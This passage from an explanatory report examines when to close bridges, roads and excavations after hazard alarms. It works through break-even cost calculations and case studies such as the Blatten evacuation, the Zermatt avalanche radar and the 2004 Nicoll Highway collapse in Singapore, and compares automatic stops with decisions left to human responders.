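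For example, suppose closing a bridge costs $200,000 a day in detours and delays, and a collapse under traffic would cost $100 million. The break-even probability of collapse is 200,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.2% a day. If the chance of collapse is higher than that, the bridge should close.

Suppose an alarm comes in and an inspection will take six hours. Closing the bridge for that time costs $50,000. If the engineer estimates the chance of collapse at 1% a day, the chance over six hours is about 0.25%, and the expected loss from staying open is $250,000. The manager should close the bridge during the inspection. If the chance is only 0.1% a day, the expected loss is $25,000, so the bridge can stay open while the engineer inspects it. A longer inspection raises both costs in proportion, so the break-even chance stays at 0.2% a day.

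The loss in this calculation should include only what closing would prevent. Closing a road below a failing slope saves the drivers, but the slope will destroy the road anyway.

*Expected utility theory for monitoring-based decision making* (Cappello, Zonta and Glišić, 2016) works through a fuller example based on a real footbridge over a busy road at Princeton University. In the invented scenario, a lorry may have damaged the steel arch, and the manager guesses there is a 30% chance of serious damage. Closing the bridge and the road for a month would cost $139,800. Leaving a damaged bridge open would cost $881,600 on average, mostly because of a 15% chance of a death. Closing therefore has the lower expected cost when the probability of damage exceeds 139,800 ÷ 881,600, or about 16%.

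The manager also has a reading from a strain sensor. A sound bridge should give a reading near zero, with a standard deviation of 300 microstrain (one microstrain is a stretch of one part in a million). A damaged bridge should give a reading of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 600. Bayes' theorem combines the reading with the initial guess of a 30% chance of damage. At 310 microstrain, the probability of damage reaches 16%, and the manager should close the bridge. The probability reaches 50% at 569 microstrain, so between 310 and 569 the manager should close a bridge that is probably sound.

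Most managers would rather send an inspector first. In the example, an inspection costs $14,320, including two days of closure, and the inspector correctly identifies 99% of damaged bridges and 80% of sound ones. Below 32 microstrain, the best choice is to do nothing. Between 32 and 750, it is to send the inspector, and above 750, it is to close the bridge for the month without an inspection. An inspector who does no better than a coin toss is never worth the money. With a much more precise sensor, an inspection is worth the money only between 327 and 348 microstrain.

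The manager should not always reopen the bridge after a report of no damage, either. In the example, closing it is still the better choice after such a report if the strain is above 877. How much the report should reassure the manager depends on how often the inspector would miss real damage. Suppose the probability of damage is 50% before the inspection. With the Princeton inspector, who misses 1% of damaged bridges, a report of no damage lowers it to about 1%. An inspector looking at the wrong end of the bridge might miss the damage 60% of the time. Even if that inspector never mistakes a sound bridge for a damaged one, a report of no damage lowers the probability only to about 38%. The Friday inspection at Stavå was closer to this second kind, and the alarms had not stopped.

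### Restriction and repair

Many structures can stay partly in use. *Quantifying the value of SHM for emergency management of bridges* (Omenzetter, Yazgan and colleagues, 2017) describes the choices for a bridge that an earthquake may have damaged. Besides fully opening or closing the bridge, the authorities can admit only light vehicles, lower the speed limit or reserve it for emergency services. Closing it is not automatically the safe choice, because a needless closure can delay injured people on their way to hospital.

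We can compare a restriction with the other options by adding its cost to the expected loss that remains. If banning lorries from the bridge in the earlier example costs $40,000 a day and cuts the chance of collapse by 80%, the total daily costs are as follows.

| Chance of collapse if fully open | Stay open | Ban lorries | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% a day | $20,000 | $44,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.1% a day | $100,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
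| 1% a day | $1,000,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 |

The ban is the cheapest option between 0.05% and 0.8% a day. At 0.1%, staying open is better than closing, but the ban is better than both.

A restriction works best when it removes the use that is causing the damage. At Stavå, passing vehicles were damaging the bridge, and heavy ones did the most harm. By Friday, the roads administration knew that the alarms were real and that nobody had explained them. It could have imposed Monday's restrictions then, at the start of a weekend with little heavy traffic, and kept the road open for cars. On a road below an unstable slope, a weight limit does not make the slope more stable. Letting fewer cars through reduces the number of people at risk but not the chance of a slide.

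Repair is the better choice when engineers know the cause, can reach it without endangering workers, and can finish before the restrictions cost more than the work. At $200,000 a day, a month's closure costs $6 million, which would pay for a large repair. But a repair that starts before the cause is known may fix the wrong thing. At Stavå, the emergency ramp was in place three days after the inspector found the damage, but a ramp at the northern end, where he had first looked, would have been useless. The repair also made the bridge vibrate in November 2021, when excavators climbed a ramp.

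The roads administration estimates that acting earlier could have saved more than 10 million euros, including costs to road users. When Hagen and Andersen reanalysed the stored data, they found signs of trouble from about 21 March, more than two weeks before the alarms increased. They also think the decision to replace the bridge should have come years earlier. Both judgements benefit from hindsight. In March an engineer would have had to request an expensive repair based on small changes in vibration, with no established criteria for interpreting them.

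### Where the rule falls short

The probability in the rule is usually somebody's judgement. In the Princeton example, if the manager's initial guess were 10% instead of 30%, the reading at which closing becomes the better choice would rise from 310 to about 525 microstrain. But not knowing the probability is a poor reason to keep a bridge open. If an engineer thinks that 0.01% and 1% a day are equally likely, the figure to use is their average of about 0.5%, which is well above the break-even of 0.2%. The rule may be most useful for questioning a decision. A manager who keeps that bridge open is assuming that the chance of collapse is below 0.2% a day, and colleagues can ask what supports that assumption.

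Comparing costs one day at a time can also hide a risk that builds up. If a bridge has a 0.19% chance of collapse each day, the rule would keep it open every day, but its chance of collapsing within 100 days is about 17%. The manager should also compare the risk over the whole period with the cost of a repair.

Pricing deaths in money is harder to defend. The Princeton calculation values a death at $3.84 million. Doubling this figure lowers the break-even probability of damage from 16% to about 10%, and measuring the bridge cannot show which value is right. The calculation also adds together losses borne by different people. The people who cross the bridge risk dying, but those who save money by keeping it open may never use it. It seems better to set a maximum acceptable risk to life first, and to compare costs only among the options that stay below it. Cappello and colleagues also assume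 that a loss twice as large is twice as bad, and acknowledge that this may not hold for very large losses.

Few managers calculate any of this. According to Cappello and colleagues, owners tend to be very sceptical that monitoring can support decisions, and managers usually act on experience or common sense. This can be reasonable, because an experienced manager may know things about a bridge that the model leaves out. But Cappello and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people favoured doing nothing, or stuck with an earlier choice, when another option was better. Other biases led people to act when they should have done nothing.

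Better sensors would not remove the need for judgement, because the decision also depends on the initial probability, the cost of each outcome and the decision-maker's attitude to losing money, none of which the sensors measure. An organisation can agree on a break-even figure before an alarm, while nobody is under pressure. A manager can still depart from that figure, but then has to explain why.

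### The evacuation of Blatten

Blatten was a village of about 300 people in the Swiss canton of Valais, below the Birch Glacier and a peak called the Kleines Nesthorn. The canton had monitored the glacier continuously since avalanches in the 1990s (Islam et al., 2025). In mid-May 2025, rock from the peak fell onto the glacier and set off a debris flow that stopped just short of the village. On the evening of Saturday 17 May, the authorities evacuated about 100 people, and Newsday (2025) reported that they would probably not return before Tuesday.

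On Monday morning geologists reassessed the mountain. Part of it had moved more than 2.9 metres, and they concluded that the falling material would probably spread further than they had thought. Swissinfo's *Landslide threat* reports that the authorities called the residents to a meeting at 10 a.m. and required them to leave the village by 11:30. Two neighbouring areas on the opposite side of the valley were exempt. According to DKKV (2025), a German disaster-prevention body, the municipality and the canton's Natural Hazards Service carried out the evacuation.

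The experts expected the slide within hours, or by Tuesday morning at the latest. They thought about two million cubic metres would come down, or five million in the worst case. The front of the glacier collapsed nine days later, on 28 May, under the rock that had piled up on it. CNR-IRPI's *The exceptional ice-rock avalanche of Blatten in Valais (CH)*, a page from an Italian research institute, estimates the total at more than nine million cubic metres. The avalanche buried 130 houses and killed one person, according to Geoprevent's *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental* (2026).

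The forecast was wrong about the date and far too low about the volume, but the decision to evacuate was right. The mass took about 40 seconds to reach the village, so residents would not have had time to leave once the collapse began. The authorities could not have calculated a probability from past events, because the valley's historical records cover snow avalanches and floods but contain no rock avalanches (Bellwald, 2026, *Anatomy of the Blatten rock-collapse debris-ice avalanche (28 May 2025)*). But a rough estimate was enough to justify evacuating. With 300 people in the village, a 1% chance of burying it amounts to three expected deaths, which outweighs the cost of housing the residents elsewhere.

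Much of the monitoring began after the decision to evacuate. Geoprevent, which supplied the equipment, installed a radar on the day of the evacuation and a camera on 27 May. The authorities published the radar data to explain why people had to stay away, which was worth doing because rock fell for days without reaching the village. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reports that many residents had appreciated the precaution but expected Blatten to be spared, as other villages had been.

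The evacuation of the Swiss village of Brienz/Brinzauls in May 2023, prompted by an early warning system, had a less clear-cut result. *A Highly Efficient Depth-Averaged Material Point Method for Geophysical Mass Flows* (2026), which uses the slide to test a computer model, reports that about 1.2 million cubic metres of rock came down on 15 June and stopped at the edge of the village. People who had stayed at home might well have survived. That does not make the evacuation a mistake, because nobody knew in May where the rock would stop. Reviewers should judge such a decision by what the authorities knew when they made it. The same standard applies to Blatten, where the outcome makes the decision look easier than it was.

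### Dividing the work at Turtle Mountain

At Blatten, geologists judged the hazard and local authorities evacuated the residents. Alberta has documented a similar division of work in detail for Turtle Mountain, where a slide of up to five million cubic metres could reach houses, a highway and a railway. The province installed more than 80 sensors there from 2003 and put the Alberta Geological Survey in charge of them in 2005. Over the next few years, the survey developed a plan with four alert levels.

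| Level | Condition | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No unusual movement, or an alarm that the geologists have explained | The survey checks the data and repairs the system |
| Yellow | Several sensors show movement that weather does not explain | The survey telephones the provincial emergency agency, which informs the municipality |
| Orange | Movement is accelerating | The emergency agency begins notifying the public, and people may leave voluntarily |
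| Red | Collapse seems likely within one to three days | The authorities evacuate the area, stop road and rail traffic and control access |

The software could not change the alert level. As at Bingham Canyon, an alarm meant only that someone had to look at the data. Staff at a government emergency desk, on duty day and night, checked that someone had done so. If nobody had acknowledged an alarm, they called members of the monitoring team at the office, on their mobiles and at home until one answered.

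The geologists set the alert level, and the municipality ran the evacuation under its own emergency plan, with help from the provincial agency. During an emergency a geologist would brief both. This arrangement lets people who understand the rock judge the danger, and leaves buses, shelters and roadblocks to people who know how to organise them. The plan named substitutes for key staff, and agreements with outside technicians specified how quickly they had to respond at each alert level.

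The plan also treated being unable to check as a reason for more caution. If the mountain started to accelerate at night or in snow, when the geologists could not see it, they were to consider making the evacuation compulsory until they could assess it properly.

The team rehearsed the plan every year in a tabletop exercise, and also held a larger exercise with the railway, the emergency services and the municipality. In its first years, the system did not face the much harder test of a real emergency. The mountain moves only millimetres a year, and the people who ran the system thought their greatest challenge might be keeping staff, managers and the public interested.

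### Who authorises reopening

Normally the body that ordered a closure also lifts it, on the advice of engineers or geologists who can judge the hazard. As the owner of the Stavå bridge, the Norwegian roads administration decided what traffic could cross after the emergency repair. Under the Turtle Mountain plan, only the geological survey could lower the alert level, and it had to report each change to the emergency agency by telephone. An inspector on site may have to close a bridge at once, as the one at Stavå did, but reopening is seldom as urgent, so there is usually time to ask a second engineer and record the reasons.

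The break-even probability for reopening is the same as for closing, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Sensors on a closed bridge will record little movement because there is no traffic. The calmer readings at Stavå over the weekend of 10 April partly reflected the lack of lorries, and the support was no stronger. Reopening in stages is safer, with light vehicles first and engineers comparing the readings at each stage with those from before the alarm. After an earthquake, a bridge that survived the main shock may still collapse in an aftershock, so its survival is also weak evidence that it is safe.

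New instruments can help officials decide when to end an evacuation. In January 2026 the authorities in Juneau, Alaska, evacuated homes below several avalanche paths and installed a radar that detects avalanches. The European Geosciences Union blog post *Practical Use of Natural Hazard Monitoring Systems during Escalating Risk Scenarios* reports that the radar gave the authorities more confidence in deciding to lift the evacuation. The post gives no details of how the readings affected the decision, and its author has worked with such radars professionally.

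Some closures last for years. According to SwissCommunity, the 90 residents of Brienz/Brinzauls had to leave again in November 2024, and the village was still off-limits after the following summer, although the danger had eased a little. *Danger in Blatten VS not yet averted*, from blue News, reports that about 70% of the destroyed village of Blatten is in the red zone, the highest hazard category. Bellwald expects residents to return by 2029, to land rated less dangerous on the new hazard map.

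Pressure to reopen grows as a closure lasts longer and costs more, but neither the money already spent nor a forecast date that has passed without a collapse is a reason to reopen. If the people of Blatten had gone home when the slide had not come by Tuesday 20 May, they would have been there when it came eight days later. Rock was still falling from the mountain onto the glacier, and in the last 26 hours before the collapse the ice was moving at more than 10 metres a day.

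## When software should act without waiting for a person

Comparing the time available with the time a person needs often shows whether a person can take part in a response at all. The authorities at Blatten could rely on geologists' judgement because they had days to act. The debris then took 40 seconds to reach the village, which was too short for anyone to check a reading, telephone the municipality and empty the houses.

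### The time test

Up to five steps come between the start of an event and a stop: detection, notification, verification, decision and execution. If these steps together take longer than the hazard takes to do harm, the software cannot wait for a person before triggering the stop.

A debris flow moving at 10 metres per second takes 200 seconds to travel from a sensor to a road 2 km downstream. A responder who needs ten minutes to read the message, look at a camera and decide will finish 400 seconds after the flow reaches the road. Software that takes five seconds to recognise the flow and five more to switch a traffic light closes the road 190 seconds before the flow arrives.

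Cars that have already passed the light need another 36 seconds to leave the danger zone, assuming it is 500 metres long and they travel at 50 km/h. That leaves at most 154 seconds for a human check. For a ten-minute check, the operator would have to detect the flow about 6.5 km above the road, and many mountain channels are shorter than that.

The test should use the fastest plausible hazard and the slowest plausible responder. A responder who averages two minutes would pass in this example but fail on a night when they took four minutes.

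If a situation fails the test, waiting for a person won't work, but software may not do any better. Most landslides in Hong Kong are small and come with little or no warning, and it is hard to predict which slope to watch. In *A Review of Slope-specific Early Warning Systems for Rain-induced Landslides*, Kwan, Chan and Shum (2015) concluded that monitoring every slope there would be neither practical nor effective, partly because there might be too little time for any emergency action.

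### The avalanche radar at Zermatt

The only road to the Swiss resort of Zermatt runs below two avalanche gullies. For 30 years, when helicopters could not fly to release the snow with explosives, the road relied on trigger lines, which an avalanche breaks as it passes. Technicians had to climb the steep slopes to replace the lines after each avalanche, and the road sometimes stayed closed until they finished. Meier, Jacquemart and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Avalanche Detection with Long-Range, Wide-Angle Radars for Road Safety in Zermatt*, describe the system that replaced the lines in December 2015. Most of them worked for the system's supplier, Geoprevent (then spelled Geopraevent).

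Two Doppler radars stand on the opposite side of the valley. They calculate a moving object's speed from the change in frequency of the radio waves it reflects. One covers a band of the mountainside about 800 metres above the road, and the other a band about 300 metres above it. The software must distinguish avalanches from helicopters, birds, paragliders and trees moving in the wind, then estimate whether an avalanche is large enough to reach the road. If it is, five traffic lights turn red and four barriers come down.

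At the same time, the system sends text and voice messages to the police, the road patrol and local observers. They can see on a map how far the avalanche travelled and check the road through webcams. If the road is clear, they can reopen it from a phone.

A powder snow avalanche reaches the road in 40 to 75 seconds, and a slower wet one takes up to 150. The reopening times give a rough idea of how long a human check takes. After the first alarm of the season, the road stayed closed for more than 20 minutes because the authorities were discussing the situation. By the end of the season they needed about five minutes, though two alarms after midnight took about 12. They knew the road was already closed, so they had less reason to hurry, but even five minutes is four times as long as the slowest powder avalanche takes to reach the road. The system therefore closes the road automatically, and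 people check the situation afterwards.

In its first winter, the system detected all 27 avalanches that the local authorities recorded and closed the road for 24 of them. Meier and colleagues report no false alarms, because an avalanche had occurred each time. But none of the avalanches reached the road, so in hindsight all 24 closures were unnecessary. Geopraevent calls this kind of closure a "false alarm" in *Avalanche detection with automatic closure and reopening of road and rail*, its page about a similar system at nearby Randa. Anyone comparing false alarm rates needs to know which definition the supplier used.

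Unnecessary road closures are hard to avoid at Zermatt. The radar must detect an avalanche high on the mountain to leave enough time to close the road, but the higher the avalanche is, the less certain it is to reach the road. Experts could not have settled whether to close the road either. They disagreed strongly when they watched recordings of the three avalanches that the software had treated as too small.

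The radar detected 244 avalanches in the winter of 2017/18, according to Geopraevent's *Avalanche radar Zermatt*. None reached the road, so that winter is weak evidence that the system saves lives. It is better evidence that automatic closures can cause little disruption if people reopen the road quickly. If each detection had closed the road for 20 minutes, drivers would have lost about 81 hours of access, compared with about 20 hours at five minutes each.

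### The debris-flow alarm at Spreitgraben

The Spreitgraben is a steep channel above the road to the Grimsel Pass in the Swiss Alps. After large rockfalls in 2009, debris flows carried about 650,000 cubic metres of material down the channel within three years. The owners of a gas pipeline moved part of the pipeline across the valley, and two houses had to be abandoned. The authorities installed an automatic alarm instead of building dams, which Tobler, Kull and colleagues (2014), in *Hazard Management in a Debris Flow Affected Area*, describe as hardly feasible because there was too much debris, too little space and too much danger to the builders.

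*Advanced Debris-Flow Monitoring and Alarm System at Spreitgraben* (Jacquemart, Tobler and colleagues, 2015) describes an alarm triggered by breaking steel lines. The lines hang into the channel from a cable across it, with stones tied to their ends. The front of a debris flow drags the stones along until the lines break at a known load. A control station then switches on four traffic lights and information panels along the road, and a horn and a flashing light warn the residents of one endangered house.

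Debris flows often come in several surges, and a broken line can't detect the next one. Until someone replaces the lines, detection relies on two radars, which measure the height of the flow, and two geophones, which measure ground vibration.

The closure doesn't wait for people to respond, but the station also sends text messages to the authorities. If a recipient doesn't confirm a message, the system telephones other numbers. Cameras with infrared floodlights let staff verify the alarm at night, and a handbook tells the municipality, the road operator and the pipeline operator what each has to do.

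Jacquemart and colleagues report that the alarm worked throughout the debris-flow seasons of 2009 to 2011. They do not count false stops or give reopening times, so their account is more useful for understanding the design than for judging its performance.

### Braking trains before the shaking arrives

Japan's high-speed railways stop trains automatically when seismometers detect an earthquake. An earthquake sends out a weak wave at about 6 km per second and a more destructive one at about 3.5 km per second. If the shaking is strong enough, or the first wave indicates a dangerous earthquake, the system cuts power to the line, which triggers the trains' emergency brakes.

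At a seismometer 70 km from the source, the fast wave arrives after about 12 seconds and the destructive one after 20, leaving roughly eight seconds to act. At 10 km the difference is little more than one second. When an earthquake starts under the sea, seismometers on the coast can give trains inland more time.

An automatic action can be worth taking even if it is only partly complete when the harm arrives. A train travelling at 270 km/h (75 metres per second) needs 75 seconds to stop if its brakes slow it by one metre per second every second. After eight seconds it is still moving at 67 metres per second, but it has lost about 20% of its kinetic energy. Sättele and colleagues count this as reducing *vulnerability*, the damage that a hazard does to something it hits, whereas a red light on a mountain road reduces *exposure* by keeping people out of the way.

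During the offshore magnitude 9 earthquake of March 2011, no high-speed train carrying passengers derailed. In the Niigata earthquake of 2004, a train near the epicentre derailed at about 200 km/h, though nobody on board died. Two earthquakes are too few to show how much the braking contributed, but the difference between them is consistent with the arithmetic. After strong shaking, staff inspect the track before trains run again.

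### How much safety engineers count on an operator

Engineers in the nuclear and chemical industries have turned the time test into general rules. A nuclear reactor has an automatic protection system that inserts control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds if a measurement such as power or pressure passes a limit. Operators can also shut the reactor down by hand, but the safety analysis does not depend on them acting quickly.

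The German nuclear safety standard KTA 3501 requires protective actions needed in the first 30 minutes of an accident to be automatic, so the designer must show that the plant stays safe for that long without help from the operators. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 uses minimum times that depend on the type of event and on what the operators have to do. These rules limit what designers may count on, but operators may still act sooner.

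Most of the thirty minutes is for working out what has happened while many alarms sound at once, rather than for pressing a button. By this standard, a person would have no role in stopping any of the fast hazards described above.

Chemical plants also limit how much they rely on an operator's response. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, does not let plants credit protection that runs through their ordinary control system with reducing risk by more than a factor of 10. Safety analysts usually apply the same limit to an operator who answers an alarm from that system, which means they assume the response fails at least one time in ten.

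Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once every 10 years, and the company accepts a rupture no more than once every 5,000 years. It needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. An operator with an alarm and enough time to respond provides a factor of 10, so an independent automatic shutdown must provide the remaining factor of 50. IEC 61511 places such a shutdown in its lowest safety class, which covers factors from 10 to 100. The highest class that process plants normally use goes up to 10,000.

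The half hour and the factor of 10 are rules, not measurements of human performance. A trained operator responding to one clear alarm may do much better, and someone woken at three in the morning may do worse. The rules are useful because they stop a company from assuming that its operator will perform excellently whenever an automatic shutdown would be expensive.

### Measuring the effect of an alarm

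Sättele and colleagues define the effectiveness of an alarm or warning system as the share of the risk that it removes. For a system that tells people to keep out of danger, they calculate it as

effectiveness = probability of detection × probability of compliance

Compliance starts at the share of people who obey a warning they trust, and falls as false alarms become more common or if people have too little time to obey. The formula leaves out compliance if the automatic action needs no cooperation, such as cutting the power to a railway.

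Sättele (2015), in *Quantifying the Reliability and Effectiveness of Early Warning Systems for Natural Hazards*, applied the method to an automatic debris-flow alarm in the Illgraben, a valley in southern Switzerland. Five sensors watch the channel. When they detect a flow, red lights and sirens warn residents and hikers at three crossings, 5 to 15 minutes before it arrives. Sättele used records of 44 debris flows over 883 days to estimate how often each sensor's readings would exceed various thresholds, with and without a flow. Sättele then combined these estimates with equipment failure rates in a probability model and searched about 59,000 combinations of thresholds for the best.

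| Setting | Flows detected | False alarms | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 99.7% | One in about 350 days | 91.2% |
| Best | 99.5% | One in about 4,000 days | 94.2% |
| Least sensitive | 99.2% | One in about 13,000 days | 94.2% |

The most sensitive setting detects slightly more flows but protects people less, because its false alarms reduce compliance. At the best setting, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5% of people who Sättele assumes would ignore a red light even when false alarms are rare. Perfect sensors would raise effectiveness only to 95%, so a barrier across the path might do more good than better sensors.

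These figures are less precise than they look, and the comparison between settings is more trustworthy than the percentages. A false alarm rate of one in 4,000 days cannot be observed in 883 days, so it depends on the curves that Sättele fitted to the data. The 5% comes from studies of pedestrians and cyclists at ordinary traffic lights. The effect of false alarms comes from the experiment by Bliss and others, which tested students who were not in danger from a debris flow.

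In the model, losing the single geophone high in the valley would reduce effectiveness from 94% to 76%, while losing all four sensors lower down would reduce it only to 93.5%. Effectiveness would drop to zero if the mobile network or the one modem that receives the alarm failed. Such failures are rare and a diagnostic check finds them within a day, so making either part perfectly reliable would add only about a tenth of a percentage point.

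Sättele and colleagues studied a rock slope above Preonzo, in southern Switzerland, where software alerted experts to unusual movement. The experts then forecast the collapse and advised on evacuating the factories and road below. The equipment had a 98.8% chance of delivering its alarms. On 14 May 2012, inverse velocity forecasts from ten of twelve sensors pointed to a collapse the next day, and about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down on 15 May. But most sensors had given the same forecast on 6 May, and the evacuation that followed proved unnecessary.

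To measure the effect of the decision-maker, they simulated the event 10,000 times under two simple rules. A cautious decision-maker evacuated if 20% of the sensors forecast a collapse for the next day, or if fewer than six sensors still worked. A tolerant one evacuated if 50% forecast a collapse, or if fewer than three still worked. The area was evacuated on the right day in nearly every run under the cautious rule, but in only 65% to 85% of runs under the tolerant one, depending on the number of sensors. With the cheapest number of sensors for each rule, the evacuations cost about 400,000 Swiss francs under the cautious rule and 215,000 under the tolerant one.

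An automatic system also needs a rule about how much risk to accept, but its owners have to choose the rule beforehand. At Preonzo in April 2012, the sensors' forecasts varied widely, and experts might have disagreed about what to do. By May the forecasts agreed well enough that even people with different attitudes to risk would probably have made the same decision. People can agree beforehand on criteria for unclear cases, as with the break-even figure for a bridge, without letting software make the decision.

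Sättele combines the two stages by multiplying their probabilities of detection. If the equipment detects 98.8% of events and people act on 75% of those, the whole system succeeds for about 74% of events. The formula assumes that people never find an event the equipment missed. That is roughly right for a responder who only answers alarms, but wrong for an engineer who also inspects the site. The hazards at Illgraben and Preonzo differ too much for a comparison of their results to show whether software or people decide better.

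### False stops and harmful stops

The most common objection to automation is that false stops cost money and lead people to ignore the red light. Shorter stops reduce both problems. Suppose closing a road for three minutes costs drivers $300 in lost time, and an avalanche hitting a car would cost $10 million. By the break-even rule for closing a bridge, the closure is worth it if the chance of a hit exceeds 300 ÷ 10,000,000, or about 1 in 33,000. If reopening takes 20 minutes and the closure costs $2,000, the chance has to exceed 1 in 5,000. A short stop can be sensible even when nearly every one turns out to be unnecessary.

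Drivers may lose patience before the calculation is finished. When an avalanche stops short of the road, Meier and colleagues want drivers to wait only one or two minutes, about as long as at a pedestrian crossing, though they accept anything under five. They warn that if closures often last longer, local people will start driving through the red lights.

Using independent sensors is another way to reduce false stops. Suppose each sensor detects 95% of events and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each day. The operator can combine several of these sensors using different rules.

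| Rule for stopping | Events detected | Chance of a false stop each day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 99.75% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is better in both respects than relying on one, but only if the sensors fail independently. Geoprevent recommends combining sensors that use different technologies and sending alarms over two independent channels. The best rule that Sättele tested at Illgraben let the reliable upper geophone raise the alarm alone, but let the lower sensors raise it only if a geophone and a radar agreed.

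A stop can also be dangerous, even if it is brief. *Improved Winter Safety for the Olivone-Campo Blenio-Cozzera Road in Southern Switzerland* (Wahlen, Soldati and colleagues, 2024) describes a road on which avalanches can also hit the stretch where cars would queue. The designers added a third traffic light to hold cars at a tunnel farther back. A train that brakes for a rockfall may likewise stop under the unstable slope.

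For these cases, the designer has to work out where the stop will leave people and equipment, and choose a state that is safe to remain in. Sometimes that means slowing down, or letting an AI agent finish moving a database before it stops. If no such state exists, or if the action could kill people when the alarm is false, the case for automation is much weaker. Emptying a reservoir, for example, is a poor candidate for automation even though software could open the gates.

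### Practice and the right to restart

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people the hardest cases while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. The Zermatt authorities needed more than 20 minutes for their first alarm and about five after a winter's practice, which suggests that people can gain such skill quickly and perhaps lose it easily. At Olivone, where two winters with little snow had produced few avalanches, Wahlen and colleagues recommend training the people responsible to interpret the data.

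Drills help, but it would make no sense to leave a person in charge of a 40-second decision just for practice. The people who verify the alarm afterwards, handle failures and restart are the ones who need the skill. They also need a fallback, because the automation will sometimes fail. A hard disk fault disabled the Olivone radar for a week in March 2024, in the middle of its busiest winter.

An operator can also test an automatic stop before giving it control. At Randa, Geopraevent ran its radar for a whole winter and evaluated more than 500 events before connecting the software to the road and rail signals. The staff could see which closures the system would have triggered and adjust the balance between safety and needless closures without stopping traffic.

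Restarting is seldom urgent, so designers can usually leave it to people. But people can also cancel an automatic action that was correct. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, emergency cooling started automatically, but operators reduced it because they misread the condition of the reactor, and the core partly melted. Operators should therefore be able to override an automatic action only under certain conditions, such as when a second instrument shows that the danger has passed.

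Software can meet such a condition itself when the evidence is simple. At Olivone, the radar keeps following each avalanche after the lights have turned red. If the avalanche stops high enough on the slope, the road reopens two minutes after the last movement. If it enters the lowest zone, the road stays closed until an authorised person checks the camera images and reopens it. The radar does not cover the area at the bottom where the snow comes to rest, so the software has no good evidence that the road is clear.

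Between December 2021 and spring 2024, the system closed the road 186 times. It reopened the road by itself 168 times, after three minutes on average, and left the other 18 cases to people. Two of those closures came at night and lasted more than two hours. No avalanche hit the road in those three winters, so the rule has not been tested in that situation. In the two busiest periods, the road was closed for about three hours over ten days and six hours over eight days. Before the radar was installed, the authorities had closed the road for days at a time.

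## When responders delay, dismiss the alarm or have reasons not to act

Dams, slopes and excavations usually fail slowly enough for people to help decide what to do, so safety depends on how they respond to alarms. An alarm may go unheard because the responder is asleep, or never sound because no one set a threshold on the reading that mattered. Responders may also dismiss an alarm, blaming the sensor, the weather or a passing excavator. They are usually right, and after enough false alarms they hardly check. A responder who believes the alarm may lack the authority to intervene and can then only tell someone else. The person with that authority may be reluctant to stop work because they would miss a deadline or lose a contract.

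These failures need different remedies. Calling a second responder doesn't help if that person can't stop the work either, and giving a manager more authority doesn't help if the manager can already stop the work but would lose a bonus by doing so. The failures also tend to occur together, as they did at an excavation in Singapore in 2004 and, in different proportions, at a Brazilian dam in 2019.

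### The Nicoll Highway excavation

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) was building a railway tunnel beside the Nicoll Highway, a six-lane road. The LTA's contractor, a joint venture of Nishimatsu and Lum Chang, was digging a trench between two concrete walls. *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (Magnus, Teh and Lau, 2004), the interim report of the official inquiry, describes it as the country's deepest excavation in marine clay. Steel struts across the trench held the walls apart by pressing on *walers*, steel beams that ran along each wall and spread the force.

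At about 3:30 p.m. on 20 April 2004, with the trench 30 metres deep, the walls caved in and part of the road fell with them, killing four people. *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (Singapore Government, 2005) gives the inquiry's final findings. The designers had overestimated the strength of the clay, so the walls were too weak, and errors in design and construction had left the bracing about half as strong as it should have been. The committee also found that warnings had been accumulating for months.

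Endicott (2013), in *Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation*, reconstructs many of them.

| When (2004) | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About January | A professor and the LTA's senior technical staff object that the computer model overestimates the clay's strength | The builder disagrees, and senior managers take no action |
| February | Walers buckle at a neighbouring section | The builder adds pieces of steel to the connections |
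| February to April | Struts on levels 7, 8 and 9 lose most of the force that should press them against the walls | None |
| By April | The wall moves further than its alarm value | Engineers raise the alarm value, twice |
| 20 April, about 8 a.m. | Walers buckle on level 9, then on level 8 | Workers try to strengthen them with concrete |
| 20 April, mid-afternoon | The damage keeps getting worse | Managers order an evacuation |

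The engineers justified each new alarm value with a *back analysis*. They changed the soil properties in their computer model until it reproduced the wall's measured movement, then used the adjusted model to predict what would happen as the trench got deeper. This can be sensible, since a threshold should change when readings show that its assumptions were wrong. But these back analyses matched only the largest displacement. They did not match the shape of the wall, which had bent so sharply that the concrete and steel were yielding. They also predicted that the forces in the struts would rise, while the measured forces were falling.

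Either mismatch was a reason to stop and find out what was happening. All the experts at the inquiry agreed that work in that area should have stopped, given the second back analysis. The committee wrote that a back analysis done to justify carrying on becomes "a treacherous contrivance".

The struts also had alarm thresholds, but only for overload. The design called for the builder to press each strut against the walls with 75% of its maximum design force. On level 9, the force fell to 15% within an hour and never rose above 35% afterwards, well below the lowest alarm at 50%. Someone checking for overload would find these readings reassuring, although the strut was barely holding the wall. An alarm for low forces would have gone off on level 7 about two months before the collapse.

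On the last morning, this gap in the thresholds misled the site engineer. The LTA's investigator later dated the first failure of a strut connection to between 9:00 and 9:15 a.m., according to Tunnels and Tunnelling. Workers could see steel buckling, but the engineer checked the computer and was reassured that the forces were below their alarm levels. The workers abandoned level 9 and moved up to level 8. The struts made loud noises for six hours before the collapse, and the order to leave came too late to save four people, including an LTA technical officer.

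People on the project therefore knew at the time that experts had challenged the design, that walers had buckled before, and that the wall had passed its alarm value. They could have worked out from their own data that the wall was yielding and the struts were slack, but they hadn't. Only laboratory tests after the collapse showed that the strengthened connection carried about half the required load and then suddenly lost most of its strength. Magnus and colleagues found that some of the strut readings were wrong and that the specialists who supplied them lacked basic knowledge. The builder also had not read the instruments in the wall every day during critical periods.

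### Who could have stopped the work

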